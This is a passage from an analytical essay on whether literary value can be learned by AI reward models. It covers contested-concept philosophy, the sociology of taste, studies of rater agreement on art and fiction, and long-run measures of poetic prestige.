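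Sui's results even suggest the opposite, since passages that depended less on the preceding story tended to get slightly higher quality scores. Zou and Xu could answer that the preceding text is only part of Y, which also includes what an ideal reader knows about people and the world. But then somebody has to supply that knowledge before a program can calculate the score.

### What imitation leaves undecided

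Choosing the works is itself a value judgement. Chakrabarty and colleagues selected their 50 authors with five doctoral students in English literature, and about two-thirds of those authors had won a major prize. The training used no ratings, but prize juries and critics had helped to determine which works it included. A developer who trained a model on bestselling thrillers would be using the same method with a different standard of quality.

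Admired works also do not please everyone. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. On the fourth view, the imitation succeeded despite the complaint.

Likelihood rewards measure a plan against the published chapter, which is only one of many that could have followed. If the author has the woman find a contract, a plan in which she sinks the boat may get no reward, even if it would lead to a better chapter. The author's weak paragraphs are also part of the target.

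The difficulty is greatest for a work that changes the standard. A model trained on earlier books will assign its style a low probability because it differs from theirs, and may assign bad writing a low probability for the same reason. Zou and Xu give the example of *The Godfather*, which surprised audiences by making criminals dignified. So many later works copied this that it became ordinary. If the film were scored by probability, its score would therefore depend on the date of the training data.

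### The reply from apprenticeship

Defenders can answer that human writers also begin by imitating work they admire, and that few would ever become original if imitation prevented it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon point out that imitation was central to the teaching of classical rhetoric. The American writer Benjamin Nugent spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders, and Saunders has noticed his own students imitating other writers.

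This is a good answer to the claim that imitation can produce only copies. A model trained on many authors may also combine their habits in ways none of them tried. But apprentices usually have other reasons to change how they write: a teacher objects, a magazine rejects them, or they want to describe something their favourite author never wrote about. Training on likelihood alone does not reward a model for departing from its examples.

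A developer could first train a model to imitate admired works, then use readers' reactions to decide which departures from those works to keep. Most language models already go through both stages. The developer would still have to decide whether an editor's dislike of an unfamiliar style is a reason to discourage that style.

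## Fifth view: literary value is made in dispute and has no fixed target

When an editor dislikes an unfamiliar style, the editor may be missing something or the writing may be bad. Under each of the first four views, something could decide which is true: the average reader, a rubric, a chosen readership or the works a tradition admires. Under the fifth view, nothing decides it permanently. Readers argue and reach a temporary settlement, and later someone reopens the question.

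Sceptics who hold this view claim that no single ranking of works exists, that rankings shift when people respond to them, and that judging literature requires taking part in the community that argues about it. A person could accept any of these claims without the others.

### Why there may be no single ranking

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that some disputes can be both reasonable and endless. His main example is an invented sport, a little like skittles. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and nobody keeps score. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters try to persuade everyone else that theirs does.

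Gallie lists seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. It praises an achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
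6. All sides accept the authority of the same original example or tradition.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps the achievement to survive and develop as well as it can.

Conditions 6 and 7 distinguish a real dispute from a confusion in which people use one word for two things. If one team wanted only to bowl fast and another only to bowl straight, they could hold separate competitions. The teams instead keep arguing because each claims to continue the same admired way of playing.

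Gallie thinks that art easily meets the first five conditions. Some critics emphasise the work itself, and others the audience's response, the artist's aim or the tradition. He admits that condition 6 fits less well, because art has many independent traditions. So if the editor and the union organiser admire entirely different traditions, they may not be arguing about the same thing, and a personal reward model for each would describe them well enough.

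Condition 3 resembles the case of the two harbour drafts, where the editor and the organiser could agree on every mark and still prefer different drafts. But Gallie thinks people also contest narrower terms. Critics may praise a painting's "colouration" for the arrangement of the pigments, for its sense of mass and distance, or for its likeness to nature. Similarly, two readers may both want "precise" prose and disagree about which prose is precise.

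Verdicts can still rest on reasons. Suppose the student who liked the harbour story is wavering, and the organiser points out that no sentence about the buyout names a person who agreed to it. The student already wants stories to be honest about towns like hers, so she switches to the wedding story. The editor does not switch, but concedes the point and thinks slightly less of the harbour story. For Gallie, the student's change of mind is rational given what she already valued, and even people who aren't converted by the argument can recognise its force. He accepts that reasons eventually run out, and that only psychology or history may explain why a style first appealed to someone.

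In the voting data, the harbour story's three-to-one lead has become a tie, and its fitted score advantage has fallen from 1.1 to 0. The data don't include the organiser's argument or the editor's smaller change of mind. A system meant to learn from such disputes would need the arguments and people's judgements before and after hearing them.

Researchers could test Gallie's account by asking readers to rate a story, showing them a critic's case against it and asking them to rate it again. He would expect the case to move wavering readers most, and some readers who firmly disagreed with it to still recognise it as a good argument. If rival schools converged after several rounds, that would be evidence against his account and for a shared standard. If readers responded only to the critic's reputation, that would suggest that status rather than reasons persuaded them.

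### The same words in a different category

In "Categories of Art" (1970), the philosopher Kendall Walton gave another reason to doubt that a text has one rank. He argued that a work's effect depends on which features we treat as standard for its category, which as variable, and which as contra-standard, or counting against membership.

Walton imagined a society with no painting, whose artists make "guernicas". These all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces protrude in different ways. In the passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), he suggests that Picasso's version would seem cold or lifeless there. People in that society would take its figures for granted and notice that it is flat, whereas we expect a painting to be flat and find the figures violent.

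The philosopher Stacie Friend extends this to literature in Cavedon-Taylor's symposium *"Categories of Art" at 50* (2020). In *Gulliver's Travels*, candidates for high office in Lilliput compete by dancing on a rope. This is one more strange custom if the book is read as a fantasy adventure, but a joke about how courtiers win promotion if it is read as a political satire. Friend suggests that readers cannot attend equally to every detail, and that the category they have in mind guides their attention.

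Walton was not a relativist, however. He thought that historical facts, such as the artist's intentions and the categories their society recognised, help determine which categories are correct. On his view, somebody who finds *Guernica* lifeless is wrong. Aesthetics Today's *Are there correct categories for perception of art?* (2014) denies that correct categories can provide this kind of objectivity.

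Even if Walton is right, a reward model that receives only the text may lack information it needs. Developers could supply the genre, date and author's stated aim, so that the model computes r(text, category) instead of r(text). This would address much of Walton's point, but a book such as Swift's would have a different score in each of its categories.

Madeleine Ransom, another contributor to the symposium, argues that people can learn categories by seeing many examples, without first learning their history. If so, a language model might learn them in a similar way. It would also be open to the errors Ransom describes. A biased set of examples can distort judgement, and experts may judge the first works in a new category by the standards of an old one, as when people judged early Fauvist paintings by Impressionist standards.

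Savcic (2025) uses Walton to argue that images from AICAN, an art-generating system, lack the outside facts needed to categorise them correctly. The problem seems smaller when a person asks a model for a satire and publishes the result as one, because the person's intentions and society can supply some of those facts.

### How rankings change when people respond to them

In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), the literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith argued that a work's survival helps it keep surviving. Once a work is canonical, people judge other works against it. They also play down the parts of it they now dislike and emphasise its form. In an extract reprinted by Morrissey (2005), she compares this process to the evolution of species.

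*Herrnstein Smith & Fish vs. Dasenbrock* (2005), a set of teaching notes from the University of Alberta, asks whether the argument is circular. A simple model called Pólya's urn shows that it need not be. Suppose the harbour and wedding stories are equally good and start with one reader each. Each new reader then picks a story with a probability equal to its current share of readers. In the long run, the harbour story's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Half the time, one story ends up with at least three-quarters of the readers, although nobody judged it to be better. A reward model trained on those numbers would learn to score the more popular story higher, even though the two are equally good.

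Real audiences also respond to the work itself. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which about 14,000 people could listen to and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some participants could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song, and different songs became hits in different groups. But songs that did best among participants who couldn't see these counts rarely did badly in the other groups, and the worst rarely did well, so a song's early popularity increased its later popularity only within limits. If the same songs had come out on top in every group, that would have counted against the sceptics.

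Reputations can also fall without any change in the text. In the same issue of *Critical Inquiry* as Smith (1983), Jerome McGann links the decline of the poet Christina Rossetti's reputation to the decline of a Christian movement that expected Christ's return. Later readers approached religious verse through other traditions. McGann thinks readers who learn this background can appreciate her poems again, so he does not treat their value as a mere product of fashion.

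The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave an account of what people gain from these changes. For *Distinction* (1979), he surveyed 1,217 people in France and found that taste was closely related to education and class. University teachers were especially likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers more often chose *The Blue Danube*. He argued that such choices mark social position and let privileged people mistake the effects of their upbringing for natural refinement.

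Bourdieu described writers, critics and publishers as competing for the authority to say what literature is and who counts as a writer. Newcomers can gain standing by rejecting the style that made established writers famous. This would be a problem for a system trained to produce whatever is prestigious now, because it could give ambitious writers a reason to abandon that style by making it easy for anyone to produce.

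Bourdieu's survey doesn't show that taste is only a way of claiming status, because education also gives people practice in comparing works, which Hume expected of a good critic. The literary critic Charles Altieri, writing alongside Smith in 1983, objected that besides power and a flattering self-image, people want to act in ways they can take responsibility for. Language models could help test Bourdieu's account by making an admired style easy to produce. If critics continued to admire it as much as before, his account would look weaker.

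Refusing to discuss value openly does not avoid these struggles. Smith argued that critics who stop making explicit evaluations leave existing authority in place by default. A developer who trains a system on past votes or famous books without explaining the choice does much the same.

### Whether judging requires taking part

The sociologist Harry Collins used the term "collective tacit knowledge" for unwritten knowledge that belongs to a group and changes with it. He contrasted balancing on a bicycle, a physical skill that a machine can acquire, with riding one in traffic, which also requires knowing what other road users expect. Those expectations differ between places and change over time, and Collins thought people keep up with them by living in the society that shares them.

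If literary judgement works like this, a model trained on last year's criticism will gradually fall out of date. This would happen even if people could put all of their taste into words, because the description would need revising as the practice changed.

Taking part does not require writing novels. Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing their research. In a test published in 2006, nine of them compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a physicist in the field. Seven could not tell which was which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

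Language models raise a harder problem for Collins. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that a computer would not become fluent in a human language unless it was fully embedded in human society. Models have since become fluent in conversation after training mostly on text, so the written record evidently contains much of what he thought could be learned only as a member of society.

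Collins's claim about change could still be right. To test it, researchers could train a model on reviews up to a certain date, then have it predict critics' reactions to books published later. If it did as well on books that broke with convention as on conventional ones, that would be evidence against the claim. If it did worse on the unconventional books but recovered when given new reviews, that would suggest that following the discussion is enough. Collins would have a stronger case if new reviews did not help and the model improved only by exchanging arguments with readers.

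### Predicting a verdict and having standing to give one

If a system correctly predicts that a magazine's editors will choose the harbour story, that doesn't settle whether they should. Similarly, correctly forecasting a prize every year doesn't qualify a bookmaker to judge it.

Smith would draw this distinction less sharply. In an essay in Fekete's collection *Life After Postmodernism* (1987), she argues that a verdict is an estimate of how well a work will serve certain people under certain conditions, even if the critic claims to speak for everyone. She says that competent critics work in some ways like market analysts. On this account, a system that reliably tells horror fans which stories will frighten them does part of a critic's job.

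She denies that this makes all verdicts equally good and calls that inference the Egalitarian Fallacy. Someone who rejects objective validity as a measure cannot then use it to declare every verdict equally valid. People can still compare verdicts in other ways, such as by how useful they are to a particular audience.

Gallie separates appraisal from prediction. When we call someone a good poet because of the poems they have written, we are saying that their work meets certain standards, not predicting that they will write more good poems. The difference matters most when a critic defends a book that nearly everyone dislikes. The review is wrong as a prediction of current opinion, but its argument may change people's minds.

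Ordinary preference training discourages this kind of dissent. If nine in ten readers prefer another book to the one the critic defends, a reward model incurs a smaller penalty for scoring the majority's choice higher, even if the critic has the better argument.

A defender of automated judges could say that human critics also earn authority through their record, so it seems arbitrary to deny standing to a system whose judgements have served readers well for years just because it is a machine. The sceptic answers that a good record gives people a reason to grant authority, but they still have to grant it, and they need ways to challenge the judge and withdraw their trust. Smith makes a related point about the Michelin guides, which have to satisfy their readers because they can buy another guide. A magazine could give an LLM judge limited standing by letting it screen submissions, provided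 that writers could appeal and editors could overrule it.

If the editors always deferred to the system, their choices would no longer be an independent check on its predictions. Next year's record of those choices would mostly repeat the system's own predictions, so its measured accuracy could rise while its judgement got worse.

A system could instead contribute arguments and let readers decide. In Gallie's example, a shrewd comment can win over a wavering supporter, and his account doesn't require the commenter to be a recognised judge. A system's comment about the harbour story could change the student's mind in the same way. If readers with opposing tastes regularly found such comments worth answering, that would be evidence against the claim that only members of a literary community can contribute to its judgements.

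## How far judges agree, and whether their disagreement is noise

Readers can argue usefully only about lasting differences. If the first view is right, most disagreement should be noise, but if the third is right, much of it should be lasting taste. Researchers could measure which is closer to the truth.

### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose the four readers rate both stories out of ten, then rate them again a month later:

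| Reader | Harbour, first time | Wedding, first time | Harbour, second time | Wedding, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Student | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Organiser | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Deckhand | 8 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The editor gives each story two points more than the student does, but both prefer the harbour story by two points, so they differ only in how they use the scale. The organiser prefers the wedding story by three points in both sessions, which is a lasting difference in taste. The deckhand reverses his preference in the second session, so he is inconsistent, but after the first session alone his preference would have looked as settled as the organiser's.

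Statisticians write each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + work + judge + (judge × work) + error

The "work" term is how much judges in general like a story, and the "judge" term is how generous a judge is. The "judge × work" term is a judge's own lasting response to a particular story, and the error is whatever changes between sessions. One rating per judge and story isn't enough to separate the last two terms. A second rating by the same judge in another session separates them, because only the lasting response recurs.

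Asking readers to choose between two stories removes differences in how they use a rating scale, since a generous reader would score both stories higher. Suppose all readers share a standard and each picks the first story three times in four. A reader asked twice will make the same choice 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the time, and two readers will agree equally often. Suppose instead that three-quarters of readers always pick the first story and the rest always pick the second. Two readers will still agree 62.5% of the time, but each will always repeat their own choice. So if readers agree with themselves more often than with each other, they have lasting differences in taste.

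Judges who rate the same work again after an hour may remember their first rating, which makes their taste look more stable than it is. After a year, they may have changed their minds for good reasons, and the method would count that change as error.

### Faces, landscapes and paintings

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this design with 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna. The women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces from 1 to 7, then returned a week later and did it again. About half of them followed their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

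| Source of variation | Paintings (%) | Faces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste (work) | 15.9 | 44.7 |
| Private taste (judge × work) | 46.5 | 25.7 |
| General generosity (judge) | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Differences between sessions | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Inconsistency (error) | 22.6 | 18.2 |

If the women had rated the paintings only once, private taste could not have been separated from inconsistency, and the two together would have left a remainder of about 69%. Treating that whole remainder as noise would have been mostly wrong, because two-thirds of it was lasting taste.

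A calculation from two correlations gives nearly the same answer. Different women's ratings of the paintings correlated at about 0.2, while each woman's ratings in the two sessions correlated at 0.71 on average. Leaving aside how generously each woman rated overall, about 20% of the variation was shared, 29% was inconsistency in each woman's own ratings, and the remaining 51% or so was private taste.

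The other women guessed how much people in general would like each picture. The shared component was higher in this group, at 51% for faces and 18% for paintings, but the difference between the groups was small for paintings. It should have been larger if the women had known of a common standard for abstract art but set it aside in favour of their own taste.

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) reports that agreement was high for faces and landscapes and low for architecture and artworks, yet people were about equally consistent with themselves in every domain. The lower agreement about art was therefore not explained by people being less sure of their own reactions to it. The researchers suggest that faces and landscapes matter to most people's behaviour in similar ways, while responses to human artefacts depend more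 on individual experience.

Stories are artefacts too, but unlike abstract paintings, they have a subject. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes earlier work by Vessel and Rubin, who found that people agreed more about pictures of real things than about abstract images, and attributed this to shared meanings. Readers may therefore agree about stories more than the women in Vienna agreed about paintings.

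### Ratings of books and poems

Most studies of texts have lacked repeated ratings. In *Are some books better than others?*, Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) analysed 566,121 star ratings from Goodreads. Differences between books accounted for 3.5% of the variation and differences between readers for 30.3%. They conclude that "extreme perspectivism" is justified, and that a stranger's rating is no guide to whether you will enjoy a book.

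However, the 30.3% measures how generously each reader rates books in general. It may reflect how readers use the rating scale, or that some enjoy nearly everything they read, and neither is a preference for one book over another. The remaining 66% mixes private taste with inconsistency. Readers also tend to choose books they expect to like, which probably hides some of the differences between books.

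Among 5,464 experienced reviewers, differences between books accounted for 7.7% of the variation in ratings. Even with shares this small, averaging enough readers' ratings gives a reliable score. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average would reach a reliability of 0.8 with about 110 ordinary readers or 48 experienced ones.

Readers also disagree about poems. Belfi, Vessel and Starr (2017), in *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry*, asked people to rate haiku and sonnets (more than 400 people, according to the Max Planck Society's *Pictures in your head*), and the participants disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing. Frame, Mehl and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Sensory Modality on Aesthetic Judgments of Poetry*, also found low agreement among 233 people who read poems, heard them or did both.

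Participants in Belfi and colleagues' study generally agreed about whether a poem's emotion was positive or negative. This is some evidence that they were paying attention, since careless readers should have disagreed about that too. But a reader could recognise a sad poem every time and still like it more on some days than on others.

Readers agree less about what they feel as they read. For *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 81 adults at a Beijing university read literary excerpts in seven parts and rated their feelings after each part. A typical reader's ratings over an excerpt had a correlation of 0.52 with the other readers' average for how pleasant the feeling was, but 0.27 for how intense it was.

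People can agree on some subtle qualities that are hard for language models to communicate. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, had one model label texts for a concept and another work out the concept from the labels. Some concepts, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to be too hard for even much stronger models, but people agreed moderately or highly on 76% of them. A model's difficulty with a quality is therefore poor evidence that readers disagree about it. However, readers who agree that a story has a comic voice can still disagree about whether it should have one.

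Agreement also depends on which works people compare. The critic I. A. Richards gave 13 poems to about 100 literature students and concluded that he had received a hundred different verdicts. Later work with his data and poems, described in *On Elementary Affective Decisions*, found significant agreement on 37 of 40 scales and very high agreement on liking. But Richards had used poems thought to differ in quality, and people agree more easily about those than about poems of a similar standard.

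### Experts and the Torrance-based story tests

The same problem affects *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024), a well-known study of expert judgement. It adapted the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which score fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Eight writers and teachers of writing proposed 126 ways to assess a story, and the researchers reduced these to 14 yes-or-no tests. One is whether the ending feels "natural and earned", and another is whether the story has both a surface and a subtext.

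Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts per story. Twelve of the stories came from the *New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a version of each one from a one-sentence plot summary. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, and the models' stories passed between 8.7% and 30.0%. These models have long been superseded, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones, but the study's data on agreement are still useful.

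Kappa averaged 0.41 across the tests, which the researchers call moderate agreement. The experts' total scores for each story correlated at 0.69. But much of this agreement could come from the large gap between the *New Yorker* stories and the rest.

The published pass rates allow a check. Suppose the experts passed stories from each source at the published rate but agreed about nothing else, so that chance decided which of GPT-4's stories passed. Kappa would then be

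κ = (variance of the four sources' pass rates) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the overall pass rate. The results for seven of the tests are:

| Test | Published kappa | Kappa from source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Originality of theme and content | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Surface and subtext | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Ending | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Perspective and voice | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Pacing | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Coherence | 0.27 | 0.28 |
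| Balance of scene and exposition | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Across the 14 tests, the calculated kappas average about 0.40, almost the same as the published average. The experts agreed that the *New Yorker* stories were better, but on most tests there is little sign that they agreed on which GPT-4 stories were better than others. Theme is the clearest exception, and voice may be another, although with only 48 stories a difference of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

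Claude's stories passed the coherence test 56% of the time but the theme test only 11% of the time, so the sources differed less clearly on coherence. This makes the contrast between theme and coherence less surprising, although we might expect experts to agree more about whether a story holds together than about whether its theme is original.

High kappas in more recent work also need careful interpretation. Saakyan and colleagues report 0.78 for whether professional writers found a phrase original and 0.72 for whether it fitted its context. They used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, because the writers marked only about 7% of phrases as original and 8% as unsuitable. Two writers who each marked 7% of phrases at random would agree 87% of the time, giving a kappa of 0.74 in this version, and at 8% it would be 0.71. The writers agreed that most phrases were neither original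 nor unsuitable, but these figures are weak evidence that they agreed on which phrases were.

Other recent data don't clearly show how far judges agree either. LiteraryTaste's kappa of 0.14 comes from general readers, and WritingPreferenceBench filtered out many disagreements before testing began.

### Lay readers against experts

Some disagreement is related to readers' training. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) compared ratings of 205 poems by 10 experts and 106 non-experts. The non-experts disagreed among themselves, and their ratings did not match the experts'. The disagreement among non-experts need not mean that any of them was inconsistent, since each might have given the same poems the same ratings a second time.

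Comparisons of human and machine writing have reached opposite conclusions, perhaps because they used different kinds of readers. In 2024, Porter and Machery found that general readers rated AI poems above poems by famous poets, including Shakespeare. Other researchers found that literary experts strongly preferred human-written stories.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, try to account for the conflict by combining five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. In four of them, the share of comparisons that favoured the AI text varied enormously:

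| Texts | Readers | AI writer | Favoured AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film synopses | 68 business students | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6 |
| Comic stories in the style of John Kennedy Toole | 10 creative writing students | 12 language models | 23.0 |
| Synopses of imaginary films | 6 literary experts | GPT-4 | 13.1 |
| The Torrance-test stories | 7 critics and writers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2 |

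The fifth dataset has 1,056 stories, mostly by older systems, which ten online workers rated. Marco and colleagues analysed all five in the same way:

1. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variation in mood and how predictable a language model found the words.
2. For each pair of texts that a reader had scored differently, they recorded the differences in these features and which text the reader preferred.
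3. They trained a separate classifier for each reader to predict the preference from the differences. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.
4. They worked out how much each feature contributed to each reader's classifier, then sorted readers with similar results into two clusters.

The algorithm had no information about who the experts were, but the clusters mostly matched expertise. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most in the mainly lay cluster, while range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and mood mattered most in the mainly expert one. The creative writing students were split between the two.

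On this account, the studies' results differ because the AI texts suited one kind of reader and not the other. The small model's synopses had longer and more complex sentences than the human ones but were easier to read, which suited the lay cluster. GPT-4's synopses were steadily cheerful, with an average mood score of 0.78. Those by the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron averaged 0.05 and varied much more, and the experts preferred them.

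This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the number of stories suggests. Only 13 of the 101 readers were literary professionals. The clustering method, k-means, returns however many groups researchers ask for, even if the readers form one continuous spread. Marco and colleagues say that standard validation supported two groups. They also acknowledge that their features miss things such as narrative framing and references to other works. None of the datasets contains poems, so applying the explanation to Porter and Machery's result is a guess.

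A bigger problem is that different readers judged different texts. No business student rated the *New Yorker* stories, and no critic rated the short synopses. Since Pron's and GPT-4's texts differ so much in mood, a classifier can use mood to predict the choices of anyone who prefers Pron, whatever their reasons. The clusters may therefore partly reflect what people read rather than what they value.

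The fifty-author experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon is better evidence because general readers and trained writers both judged its imitations. Before fine-tuning, the general readers leaned towards the AI passages on quality, while the trained writers clearly preferred the human ones. Random inconsistency would pull both groups towards an even split but could not put them on opposite sides of it, so at least some of the gap reflects a real difference between their standards.

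### How much is noise

None of these studies of texts reports how often readers agree with their own earlier verdicts, so any estimate for literature has to come from studies of pictures. In Leder and colleagues' data, inconsistency and private taste together produced a share of the variation in ratings, and inconsistency made up about a third of that share for paintings and about 40% for faces. If literature is similar, most of the disagreement that remains after allowing for how readers use the rating scale is lasting taste. The noise could well be greater for fiction, because attention varies more over a 3,000-word story than over five seconds with a painting.

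A fairly modest study could settle whether readers' disagreement is noise. Sixty readers, including editors, forum regulars and people who read only for pleasure, could each read the same 30 stories twice, a month apart. The stories should be of a similar standard, so that agreement doesn't come mostly from a few obviously bad ones. Readers could say both which stories they liked and which they thought were well written, since they may agree more about one than the other. At 15 minutes a story, the study would take 900 hours of reading.

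The repeats would also show how accurate a personal reward model could become. If a reader makes the same choice 80% of the time when shown a pair again, and is equally consistent on every pair, they pick their preferred story about 89% of the time, and no model could predict their choices better than that. If they make the same choice 95% of the time, the limit is about 97%. The personal models in LiteraryTaste reached 75.8%, and without repeated choices we can't tell how much of the remaining error a better model of each reader's taste could remove. If readers agreed with themselves no more often than with one another, there would be no personal taste to learn, and developers would do better to collect more votes.

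## Whether standards carry over between cultures and periods

Collecting more votes makes a reward model better at predicting the preferences of the people who voted, but may not help it predict those of readers in another country or century. A standard could also last for generations in one country and matter little in another, so claims that it holds across periods and claims that it holds across cultures need separate evidence.

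### A century of reviewed and obscure poetry

In *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, Underwood and Sellers (2016) measured how quickly standards for English-language poetry changed between 1820 and 1919. They used fourteen selective British and American periodicals to choose 360 volumes, mostly by sampling reviews. Hostile reviews counted as much as kind ones, because they too meant that an editor had thought the book worth discussing. The scholars then picked another 360 volumes at random from a large digital library, leaving out any poet already in the first set.

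Their model uses only how often each of the 3,200 most common words appears in a volume. Logistic regression gives each word a positive or negative weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the volume came from the reviewed set. The researchers tested the model only on poets whose books it had not trained on, so it could not succeed by recognising a poet's habits.

The model was right 77.5% of the time, or 79.2% with an adjustment for date. Graduate students and professors who guessed from single pages were right 64% of the time, though the model had whole books to work from. The model rated a volume as more likely to have been reviewed if it had concrete words and a bleak tone. "Hollow" and "bitter" raised the estimate, while "homes", "valour" and frequent use of "we" lowered it. Many of the volumes with the lowest scores were patriotic or religious verse meant to uplift.

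To test whether the standard lasted, Underwood and Sellers trained each model on volumes from a single quarter-century and had it classify the whole collection. On average, these models were right 76.8% of the time. That figure includes volumes from each model's own quarter-century, but if the models did as well on those as the full model did, their accuracy on the other 75 years would still be about 76%. One model trained only on poetry from 1845 to 1869 was tested on volumes from as late as the years when T. S. Eliot was publishing.

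The standard was less clear before 1840, when the full model's accuracy was only 66.7%. The model may also have partly learned to spot minor American verse, since it classified 83.5% of American and Canadian volumes correctly but only 74.7% of British and Irish ones. The random volumes came mainly from American libraries, which hold more obscure American poets than obscure British ones.

Underwood (2017) reports in *Finding the great divide* that a similar model of fiction was about 72.5% accurate for 1850 to 1949. Over that century, the link between sales and prestige weakened. Authors who sold well between 1850 and 1874 also tended to write in the style that elite magazines reviewed, but this was much less true between 1925 and 1949. A developer's choice between sales and reviews as a measure of quality would therefore matter more for fiction from 1930 than for fiction from 1860.

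*Comparative Analysis of Preference in Contemporary and Earlier Texts Using Entropy Measures* (Mohseni, Redies and Gast, 2023) compares older canonical fiction with non-canonical fiction, and contemporary bestsellers with books that sold less well. It measures how irregularly features such as noun use vary through a book. Noun and verb use varied more irregularly in the canonical books and the bestsellers than in their comparison groups. Pronoun use varied more irregularly in the canonical books but less irregularly in the bestsellers.

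Separate classifiers distinguished the older groups with 77.3% accuracy and the contemporary ones with 79.4%. Despite the similar accuracy, a single classifier might not work in both periods, because anything it learned about pronouns from the older books would mislead it on the newer ones. The measure of success also differs, since the older books were judged by whether they became classics and the newer ones by whether they became bestsellers.

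### How reputations can change while standards hold

Literary judgments have often reversed from one period to another. Samuel Johnson complained in 1779 that John Donne and similar poets forced unlike ideas together, and in 1921 T. S. Eliot defended the same poets against that complaint. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in his lifetime and became a classic in the 1920s.

These reversals can happen without any change in the standard that Underwood and Sellers measured. Their model separates poets whom editors noticed from poets whom editors ignored, and most famous quarrels are about poets whom editors noticed. If critics rank one reviewed poet above another in 1850 and reverse the order in 1910, the model's predictions for both poets are equally accurate in both years. The model also has no information about rhyme or free verse, which critics argued over fiercely. When a reviewer's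 opinion was clear, it correlated only weakly with the model's probability.

Christina Rossetti's reputation fell along with the religious movement behind her poems, yet the end of her poem "Echo" has the kind of wording that the model associates with reviewed poetry.

A poet's standing could also fall because the standard rose. Words typical of reviewed volumes became more common in all volumes as the century went on, so Underwood and Sellers let the model's dividing line between reviewed and obscure volumes rise over time. If the line rose from 0.45 in 1850 to 0.60 in 1910, a new volume scoring 0.50 would be classed as reviewed in 1850 but obscure in 1910, even though the model gave every word the same weight in both years. Poets who said they were rejecting Victorian taste by insisting on concrete images may therefore have been taking further something that reviewers had favoured for decades.

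The rising line makes the result a little less useful for prediction, because Underwood and Sellers estimated its slope from the whole collection. Someone with only the volumes available in 1870 could have ranked the new books of 1900 against one another but might have put the cut-off in the wrong place.

Underwood and Sellers can't say why the standard was so stable. Herrnstein Smith's idea that canonical works become the measure for later ones would help explain it. Other standards may have been less stable. The Centre for Humanities Computing, which studied 9,000 novels, suggests that difficult prose in English-language fiction may have gone from being seen as a strength to being seen as a fault over the last century.

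### Martindale on the pressure for novelty

The psychologist Colin Martindale thought that artistic standards had to keep changing. The argument in *Aesthetic Evolution* (Martindale, 1986) starts from experiments suggesting that people like a moderate amount of stimulation. A work loses some of its effect each time people meet it or something like it, so artists who want the same effect must make each work a little more novel, surprising or complex than the last.

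Critics of earlier theories like this objected that one generation's boredom should not affect the next. Martindale answered that audiences are replaced gradually. Nearly everyone who read French poetry on 2 January 1650 had also read it the day before, and the few newcomers had to catch up with the rest.

He also used a finding about animals to explain why change is gradual. An animal rewarded for responding to a 200 Hz tone but not to a 100 Hz tone will respond most strongly to a tone of about 220 Hz, which is farther from the unrewarded tone. Something similar could explain the rising line in nineteenth-century poetry, if readers who preferred dark poems to cheerful ones liked slightly darker poems even more.

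Martindale expected poets working within a style to find novelty through increasingly dreamlike associations, and to loosen the style's rules when that became too hard or stopped working. Nineteenth-century French poets accepted that "like" should join things that are alike. Once poets dropped that rule, Paul Éluard could write that the earth is blue like an orange. Looser rules make easy combinations surprising again, so Martindale expected dreamlike content to fall when a new style arrives and then start to rise.

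Martindale tested the theory that poetry changes because readers get bored. He ran samples from 109 British poets through a program that counted words from a dictionary he had designed, and reported that the results supported the theory. But word counts can show only that the poems changed in the predicted way, not that boredom caused the change.

If Martindale was right, the value of a surprise depends on what readers have already read, so a reward model would need their reading history as well as the text. A reader who had seen ten similar twists would probably like the story about the singer in the shower less. He also expected art to change faster when people see more of it, so if a language model produced millions of stories in one style, readers might tire of that style quickly.

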